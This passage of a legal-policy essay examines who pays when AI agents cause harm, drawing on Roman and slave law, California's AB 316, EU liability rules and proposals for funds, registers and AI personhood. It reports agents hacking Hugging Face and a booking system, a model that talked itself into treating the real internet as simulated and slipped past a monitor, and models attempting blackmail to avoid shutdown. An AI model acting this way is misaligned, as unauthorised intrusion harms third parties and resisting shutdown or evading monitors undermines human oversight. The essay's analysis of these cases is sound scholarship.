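Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September. LASST argues that responding to the Hugging Face breach diverted its work and resources, and it wants a court order against further unauthorised access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

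California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He compared the company's conduct to a public nuisance, a wrong against the whole community, and asked for financial penalties and changes to its practices (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

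Unlike many victims in the American South, Hugging Face has a rich and identifiable defendant, but it has chosen not to sue.

### Blaming the machine

OpenAI cannot defend itself in California simply by saying that its models acted on their own. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The judges in *Snee v. Trice* had excused a planter partly because the people he enslaved had wills of their own. AB 316 rules out a similar excuse for software, whether or not the software has anything like a will.

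The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. Anthropic could therefore point to Irregular's part in a faulty test. Plaintiffs must also still prove their case. LASST relies partly on a computer crime law that requires knowing access, so it alleges that OpenAI's staff knew what the agents would do or deliberately avoided finding out. If the court finds that they did neither, AB 316 will not satisfy the knowledge requirement.

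Foreseeability may matter more than the barred defence. A company surprised by the first break-in could plausibly say that nobody had expected it. That argument is much weaker now that four companies have disclosed such incidents. Bonta says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI.

The European Union has taken a different approach in its product liability rules, which date from 1985 and were updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour makes the product defective and causes harm. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness,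 and a court can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

But only private individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will not have to repay money that the agent loses. It mentions JPMorgan, which makes the client bear its agent's losses. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, because Hugging Face is a business and the models were still in testing.

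A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped some of these victims. It would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, it would also have let courts presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims outside product liability still depend on each country's law.

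In October 2026 members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving such rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes one Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". The comparison works well for an AI product that injures someone at home, which the new directive already covers. The unresolved cases mostly involve businesses and lost money. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) points out that the recent incidents also raised the problem of harm during testing, before a product is on sale.

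### One loss under three rules

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Suppose a travel agency rents an AI agent from a developer and tells it to find rooms in a full hotel. The agent gets into the hotel's booking system and cancels other guests' reservations, and the hotel loses $100,000.

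| Rule | What the hotel must prove | Who bears the loss if the travel agency and the developer were both careful |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The travel agency or the developer was careless | The hotel |
| Vicarious liability | The AI agent did wrong while working for the travel agency | The travel agency |
| Strict liability for AI agents | The AI agent caused the loss | Whoever the legislature chose |
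| The EU's new directive | Not available to a business | The hotel |

Under a fault rule, the hotel might show that the travel agency had ignored a warning and that the developer had skipped an obvious test. A court that found the developer 70 per cent to blame could make it pay $70,000 and the travel agency $30,000. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, if the courts consider AI socially useful. He thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security.

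A claimant may be able to prove fault without fully explaining how the software works. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court could infer fault from the event itself. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine a system's goals, its ability to predict results and its safety design as evidence about the people who built and used it. This would not make the AI a legal person.

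Anthropic's experience suggests some caution about using a model's written reasoning as evidence. In July the company relied heavily on what its models had written about their beliefs, and later regretted it. One of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it classified the targets as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. A judge who read the same record might reach the same wrong conclusion.

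Vicarious liability would make the travel agency pay the full $100,000 even if it had been careful. But the rule applies only if the software itself committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court could ask whether a careful human clerk would have cancelled the bookings, and treat the software's failure to meet that standard as the wrong. This would be a legal fiction, similar to the Roman instruction to judge a slave's contract as if he were free. The hotel would be paid, but the travel agency could not recover anything from the software.

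Strict liability does not depend on such a fiction. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes the security expert Jack Nelson, who compares a developer to a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage. Nelson was describing carelessness, but under the English rule a tiger's owner had to pay even if he had locked the cage. If the same rule applied to AI agents, even a careful developer would owe the hotel $100,000.

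The strongest reason to hesitate over making developers liable is that many customers may run the same agent. If AI agents used by 1,000 travel agencies made the same mistake on the same day, and each mistake cost a hotel $100,000, the losses would total $100 million. A developer that had to pay all of it might go bankrupt, leaving most of the hotels unpaid. Making the travel agencies liable would spread the loss, but they have less control over how the agent behaves. Lior thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with companies sharing it when their choices in hosting or using a model contributed to the harm.

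### Punishing a model

When Amy stole a letter, the court could punish her because she was a person who had broken the law. A court might find nobody it could punish for the Hugging Face break-in. The model is not a legal person, and the main federal hacking law applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official quoted by Tucker, thinks it would be hard to attribute an AI agent's intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the department could still consider a case against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

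A regulator can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company it had accused of misleading customers about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed from customers' photos. In 2022 the weight-loss company WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

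These orders stopped the companies from profiting from data they should not have had or used. The models had not harmed anyone by acting on their own. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, came closer to responding to what a system had done. Rite Aid's facial recognition had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and employees had followed or accused some of them. The company had to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, and could not use facial recognition for security for five years.

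Deleting a model destroys its owner's property, so the first tension applies almost unchanged. The company loses its investment, and customers who depend on the model may have to replace it. As with a deodand, the size of the loss has little to do with the harm. Two models might each cause $100,000 of damage, but deleting one that cost $50,000 to train is a much lighter penalty than deleting one that cost $50 million.

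This objection is weaker if the purpose is prevention, since deleting a dangerous model stops it from doing more harm. But a company that keeps the data and training code can build another model with the same fault. Retraining may do more good. When Anthropic simulated parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in one exercise about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic cannot fully explain the improvement, though it suspects changes in training.

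### When the order is unlawful

Celsus, unlike Julian, excused a slave who obeyed an unlawful order. AI agents raise a different problem, because their designers can decide in advance which orders the agents will refuse.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that AI agents should serve their principals only within the law. An agent would refuse an illegal task even if its operator insisted. They would start with the highest-stakes settings, such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They worry about "AI henchmen" that commit crimes for whoever controls them. Governments have always needed human officials to carry out their orders, and some officials refuse illegal ones. A government that replaced its officials with obedient software would no longer face such refusals.

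O'Keefe and his co-authors propose placing legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights. They point out that current models can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, whereas earlier writers had imagined translating a few laws into computer code.

The 2026 incidents provide evidence both for and against this proposal. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so at least some models respond to the limits of their authority. But Mythos 5 shows that an agent that knows the law can still break it after misjudging the facts. Early on, it reasoned that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet were real, and then it convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

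The law may also be unclear, as it was when two federal courts disagreed about Perplexity's shopping assistant. An agent designed to obey the law would have had to guess which court was right. If it refused whenever it doubted that a task was legal, it would turn down a lot of lawful work, including the security tests that companies pay for.

An AI agent that must obey the law would also have to obey unjust laws. In the 1850s, American law required officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and a strictly obedient agent would have helped the officials. Requiring agents to obey only core constitutional and criminal law would reduce this danger but not remove it, since the law on returning runaways rested on the Constitution. Someone would also have to choose which laws count, and that may well be the company that trains the agent.

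If the law placed duties on AI agents, an agent's breach could count as the wrong required for vicarious liability. For example, if the travel agency's agent had a duty not to enter the hotel's system, the hotel could sue the travel agency for the breach without asking the court to imagine a human clerk in the agent's place. The duty would not by itself compensate anyone, because the agent has nothing to pay with.

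### Copies, updates and open weights

When a Roman owner surrendered a slave to the victim, the owner lost both control of the offender and something valuable. Surrendering an AI agent would have neither effect, because the developer could give the hotel a copy and keep running the original. The hotel might not want software that had just damaged its business, and if the copy was valuable, the hotel would also get the developer's trade secrets.

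It is also unclear what the developer should hand over. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and a company can run many copies of the same weights at once. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven separate runs, four of which attacked the same company. If the offender was the run, the developer had nothing left to surrender, because each run had ended. The model remained, but surrendering it as the offender would have taken it away from every customer who used it, most of whom had nothing to do with the incidents.

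Updates make this worse. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the company did not find it until August, after it had released newer models. If liability ended when the offender died before trial, as it did in Rome, a company could escape it by shutting down the old version and releasing a new one.

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and change them. Surrendering such a model, or ordering the developer to delete it, would achieve little because the developer cannot recall the copies. Making liability follow every copy would also make little sense, since thousands of people who had downloaded the model would then be liable for harm done by one user's agent.

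Liability for AI agents therefore has to depend on what people did. AB 316 covers those who developed, modified or used the system, and ending a run or deleting a copy does not change who they were. It can still be hard to decide who is liable. Axios, for example, asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on a cloud company's computers and harms another firm. The EU's new directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can be liable for the defects.

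### Agents without a known owner

An AI agent could also keep working after its link to an owner is lost. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a newsletter that software writes, sends out and collects payments for. The newsletter could continue even if the record of who owned it were lost. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly suggests that if agents create other agents without being told to, nobody would own the new agents.

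Fagan would make an agent's creator its owner if someone can trace the agent to them. If nobody can, and the agent runs on a server that only one person or company uses, the server's owner would own the agent. An untraceable agent on a large cloud service would belong to whoever first gained control of it. If nobody had a reason to take control, the government or a charity could pay a bounty for doing so. Fagan is mainly concerned with untaxed income and other social costs, and the rule gives someone a reason to take charge of the agent.

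Past harm makes it harder to find a new owner for an agent. Suppose the newsletter agent is worth $20,000 to a new owner but has already caused $100,000 of harm. If liability follows the agent, as it followed slaves and animals in Rome, nobody will claim it. Even if the new owner could surrender the agent instead of paying, he would gain nothing by taking it, so a bounty would still be necessary. If liability does not follow the agent, someone will claim it for its $20,000 value, but the victims will have to find the person who set it up.

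Under Roman law, the former owner of an escaped bear owed nothing for the harm it did. A similar rule for AI agents would reward companies for losing control of them. AB 316 avoids this problem because a developer remains the developer after an agent escapes, but the victim still has to find out who the developer was. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests. According to Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker*, Hugging Face had already gone to the police by then, without knowing whose agents had broken in.

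## Proposals to give AI agents a fund, a register or legal personhood

Someone harmed by an AI agent has to find the person or company behind it, who may be unable to pay. To solve these problems, reformers propose giving each agent a fund to cover its debts, a public record of who is responsible for it, or legal personhood, which would let the victim sue the agent itself.

### A digital peculium

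Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, took the idea of a fund from Rome in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. He asked who should pay if a program that traded shares or bid on eBay went out of control and bought at inflated prices. Under his scheme, an owner who registered a program and set aside a fund for it would owe no more on its contracts than the fund contained. An owner who did not register would be liable for everything the program did. The limit would probably not apply to fraud, or to dangerous goods that killed or injured someone.

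A Roman supplier could not easily find out how much a peculium held or who else had a claim on it, and the master could take it back. Katz mentions these weaknesses in a note, and his register deals with most of them. The register would list the program's owner, the size of the fund and possible claims on it. Each new deal would reserve part of the money. If a program had $10,000 and earlier deals had reserved $7,000, a seller would know that only $3,000 was available. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund. It would probably require the whole sum as a deposit at first, then accept an annual fee in place of part of the deposit once it knew how risky the program was.

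The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo considered a "digital peculium" for AI in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (2023), find the idea fascinating but point out that the action on the peculium was only one of six that Roman creditors could use. They want a similar range of remedies for AI and suggest modern versions of the others. An owner who gave an AI system a particular job would be fully liable for deals within that job, while claims over anything else might pass to the developer. An owner who profited from joint work by a person and an AI system would have to pay even if nobody could tell which of them had caused the breach. If several companies' systems colluded on prices, the owners who benefited would pay into a pool, and a court would divide it among the victims.

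This set of options is closer to Roman law than a single cap is, and the cap would apply in fewer cases. A Roman master who appointed a slave to manage his shop owed the shop's debts in full. A company that puts an AI agent in charge of buying its office supplies has done much the same thing. The cap would mainly help operators who gave an agent some money and left it to find its own business.

Heine and Quintavalla also see a lesson in the dispute over which kind of Roman liability came first. Starting with limited liability lets owners experiment without risking bankruptcy, while starting with full liability protects the people who deal with them. But even if historians could establish the Roman order, a modern legislature would still have to decide whom to favour.

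### A fund of $10,000 and a debt of $80,000

Suppose an AI agent with a fund of $10,000 orders $80,000 of work on its operator's warehouse. The builder finishes the job, and the operator refuses to pay. The work consists of $30,000 of repairs that the warehouse needed and $50,000 of decoration that nobody wanted.

| Rule | Operator pays, including the fund | Insurer pays | Builder loses |
|---|---|---|---|
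| Pure cap | $10,000 | Nothing | $70,000 |
| No cap if the operator authorised the order | $80,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cap, plus the value of any benefit to the operator | $40,000 | Nothing | $40,000 |
| Compulsory insurance for the whole debt | $10,000 | $70,000 | Nothing |
| Compulsory insurance for up to $50,000 above the fund | $10,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |

The third rule follows the Roman order of calculation. The operator first pays $30,000 for the repairs, and the fund then covers $10,000 of the remaining $50,000. Ulpian made a similar distinction when he counted propping up a house, but not adding ornamental stucco, as a benefit to the master.

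A pure cap is easier to defend if the builder could have looked up the fund and then refused the job or asked the operator to confirm it. But a hotel has no chance to check a register before an AI agent breaks into its booking system. If the hotel lost $100,000, a fund of $10,000 would cover a tenth of the loss. The Romans did not use the peculium to limit what a master owed for a slave's wrongs. Heine and Quintavalla would add liability insurance for harm of this kind.

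Insurance works well if losses are rare and unconnected. If one agent in a hundred caused a $70,000 claim each year, an insurer would need $700 a year per agent, before its own costs. With 1,000 agents, it would collect $700,000 and expect to pay ten claims. But in *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) warn that copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes. If all 1,000 agents went wrong in the same year, the claims would come to $70 million.

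Compulsory insurance would pay the victim and spread the loss among owners. The levy on slaveholders under the Code Noir also spread losses among owners, but it compensated the owner of an executed slave.

### Registering someone responsible

Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule that would require every AI agent that makes contracts to have a person or company, named in a register, who is accountable for everything it does. They point out that companies already have to register before they can bring or defend lawsuits in a state's courts.

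They also see a difficulty, because few legal systems make people pay for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and an operator who gives an agent a very general instruction may not have foreseen or authorised much of what follows.

Roman and Louisianan owners had to pay for their slaves' acts even when they could not have foreseen them, but they could hand over the slave instead. This suggests that a legislature could make registered operators liable for unforeseeable harm, and that operators would then ask for a limit on that liability. Blycha and colleagues propose registering AI agents as legal objects tied to identified legal persons. They say strict liability will discourage companies from using agents unless the companies can manage and insure the risk.

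Finding the right person is a separate problem. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

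Arbel and colleagues point out that people who may be liable for their agents would prefer to be untraceable. A register would therefore need a penalty for staying off it. Katz proposes unlimited liability, but that would do little to deter an operator whom nobody can find. A stronger penalty would be for businesses to turn away unregistered agents, but businesses would first have to recognise those agents. Perplexity, for example, declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise its shopping assistant.

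### Personhood in parts

In 2017 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to consider a "specific legal status for robots". As Chesterman recounts, the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission's later liability proposals targeted companies instead.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than what the system really is. Like Kurki, they treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant separately. On this view, an AI agent could make contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it was conscious.

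Their hardest case is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running after its owner dies. A register would then identify only the dead owner. They would treat the agent as maritime law treats a ship, so a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software. The court could also cancel the agent's registration, which would shut it out of legitimate business, much as medieval courts put outlaws beyond the law's protection.

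Alexander, Simon and Pinard argue instead, in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), that lawsuits against things such as ships give the thing no legal standing and only let a court decide the claims of owners who are absent or unknown. This explanation fits most of the ship cases better than the idea that the ship itself is guilty. If they are right, a legislature could let courts seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. The comparison with ships therefore supports a fund more than personhood.

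A ship also cannot copy itself, but Leibo and colleagues accept that a penalized agent might do so and obtain new credentials. They suggest keeping a permanent record of which agent created which.

Arbel and colleagues try to avoid the problem of copies by making a company the legal person. Their "A-corp" would have human owners but AI managers, and could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The managers could give other agents limited permissions, and would have reason to choose those agents carefully because the company could lose its money and computing power after a bad choice. A victim would sue the company without having to work out which copy had done the harm.

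*Human Indignity* (2018) describes the law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can already effectively give software legal personhood by putting it in control of an American limited liability company. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, wanted to ban businesses run by algorithms because he expected them to be useful mostly for crime.

### Trading with AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving rights to AI systems themselves. Future systems with human-level ability and goals that conflict with ours would be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for some civil wrongs, as companies can. The paper argues that these rights would give both humans and AI systems a reason to keep the peace.

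Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two sides end up worse off because each does what is best for itself. Suppose that humans and AI systems each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. Then suppose that enforceable contracts let them trade, which adds 3 to what each gets when both hold back. Each now gets 6 if both hold back, so neither would gain by attacking for 5. Each still has to trust the other to hold back, because holding back against an attacker still brings 0.

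In their view, a right not to suffer needless harm, which the law gives some animals, would have little effect because it would not create any trade.

The history of slavery suggests that courts would also have to enforce these contracts against humans, because a party that cannot enforce a promise has little reason to rely on it. In *Jackson v. Bob*, an Arkansas court refused to enforce a promise of freedom in return for work.

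Some experts fear that giving AI systems rights would stop humans from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance one right against another, and that a shutdown procedure would be no less safe or practical if AI systems had rights. Companies also have rights, and courts can still dissolve a company.

### Whether liability can deter something that owns nothing

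The seventh recurring tension is that enslaved people had duties without rights. Courts and masters could threaten them with pain, prison and separation from their families, all of which they feared. Fining them made little sense because they owned nothing, as Taney recognised in Amy's case. AI agents own nothing either, and nobody has shown that they fear anything.

Leibo and colleagues adopt Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, so the law must give it property before threatening to take any away. Roman masters could make a similar threat to enslaved people who relied on a peculium.

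The argument works only if losing money affects what the software does. Heine and Quintavalla think legal incentives can influence developers but not AI systems themselves. Arbel and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent pursuing a goal needs money and computing power, so it has a reason to avoid losing them whether or not it is conscious. They also cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

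This reasoning applies better to a long-running agent with a budget than to one that exists for a single task. If an agent stops running once it has bought the chairs, emptying its fund a year later will not deter it. The court also has to take the money from the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is punished whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, the punishment will never change what Betty does.

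Even an agent that responds to losses can lose only what it has. Suppose an agent can gain $5,000 by taking a risk that has a one in ten chance of causing $80,000 of harm, for which it would certainly be liable. If the agent has a fund of $10,000, its expected loss is $1,000, so it comes out ahead on average by taking the risk. An operator who had to pay the full $80,000 would expect to lose $8,000 and would want the agent to be more careful.

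This is a reason to keep operators liable even if their agents own property. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But they doubt that this is enough, because operators cannot watch every decision without losing most of the benefit of using an agent. They compare an operator to Wal-Mart, which may be unable to predict that an employee will commit murder, though the law can still threaten the employee with punishment.

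### Hiding behind an empty shell

If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. Chesterman, citing a 2017 article by Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, calls this "an empty formality" if the car owns nothing. He fears that developers would build autonomous systems and then disclaim control over them.

Requiring a fund or insurance before an agent can trade helps, but operators could still divide their money to keep most of it out of creditors' reach. A company with twenty agents might give each a separate fund of $10,000. If one agent ran up a debt of $80,000, the creditor could collect $10,000, and the other $190,000 would be out of its reach. Ulpian allowed something similar when a slave had two shops in Rome on opposite sides of the Tiber, ruling that creditors of one shop could not claim the stock of the other.

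Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay if they used it to commit fraud. Chesterman would rather start from existing law, with code that investigators can trace, strict duties of oversight, and financial security for possible harm. He would accept special companies for AI systems if their limits on liability were transparent and they followed the rules for other companies. This is close to the A-corp, but he sees no need for it yet.

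### The comparison with slavery

Chesterman also thinks Rome's "long discarded laws associated with slavery" are a poor basis for a modern reform, especially since legislatures can create limited liability without them.

Heine and Quintavalla reply that they are not offering Roman law as a blueprint, and stress that slaves were people who could think and feel. They say they are interested only in how the law divided risk when an owner could not control everything done in his name. This is a fair defence of studying the rules on creditors, but a weaker defence of using the peculium as a model for incentives, because that incentive depended on what eating better or buying freedom meant to an enslaved person.

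Katz's article shows how easily the comparison can go wrong. He writes that educated slaves in the cities were valuable, so "only foolish masters would maltreat them". Virginia's legislators relied on much the same assumption in 1669, when they excused masters who killed slaves while punishing them. In a note, Katz compares asking how early Roman law punished slaves to asking how to punish a television. The joke describes the slaves' legal status as things, but it leaves out the people who suffered the punishment.

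If AI systems had interests of their own, comparing them to slaves would no longer trivialise slavery, but it would show that the proposals are wrong. A digital peculium would be a fund that an owner lets a worker manage but can take back, and the worker would have no right to leave. The A-corp would have a similar problem, because AI managers would do the work and humans would own the company.

Chesterman sees no evidence that any present system is conscious, but accepts that refusing to recognise a conscious system might repeat past exclusions. Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Arbel and colleagues keep the moral question separate from their practical case, but say that consciousness would be a further reason for personhood. Alexander and colleagues explain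 that the distinction matters because the law creates companies for its own purposes and can abolish them, but recognises human beings because of what they already are. A system with interests would have a claim to the kind of personhood that humans have, and a fund or a company would not satisfy that claim.

### States that have ruled out AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho was the first, in 2022, with a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. North Dakota followed in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024).

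Sources conflict on whether Tennessee has passed its bill. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, which counts bills in twelve states since 2022, lists Tennessee as the fourth state to pass one. But on 29 June 2026 The Regulatory Review still described Tennessee's bill as pending, along with bills in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. Oklahoma's House of Representatives had passed its bill in March by 94 votes to 2.

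Cody Maynard, who proposed the Oklahoma bill, gave much the same reason as Chesterman. He wanted to make sure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. A ban prevents a company from blaming an electronic person with no money, but the victim still has to prove a claim against the company. California's AB 316 addresses blame-shifting more directly by forbidding defendants to blame the AI's autonomy.

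Some of the bills also declare that AI systems cannot be conscious. *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio* calls this especially unwise because legislators cannot settle a scientific and philosophical question. It treats a ban on personhood as a harder choice, but advises against a lasting decision for now. A later legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it says they close the question permanently.

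The bans would probably not affect Katz's fund or a register of operators, because both treat the AI agent as somebody's property. A simple ban might not stop Bayern's method either, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. Ohio's bill could reach further. It would deny AI systems legal rights as spouses, managers or property owners, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. If a court read "managers" to include those running a company, the bill would prohibit A-corps in Ohio, even those with human owners and plenty of money to pay their victims.
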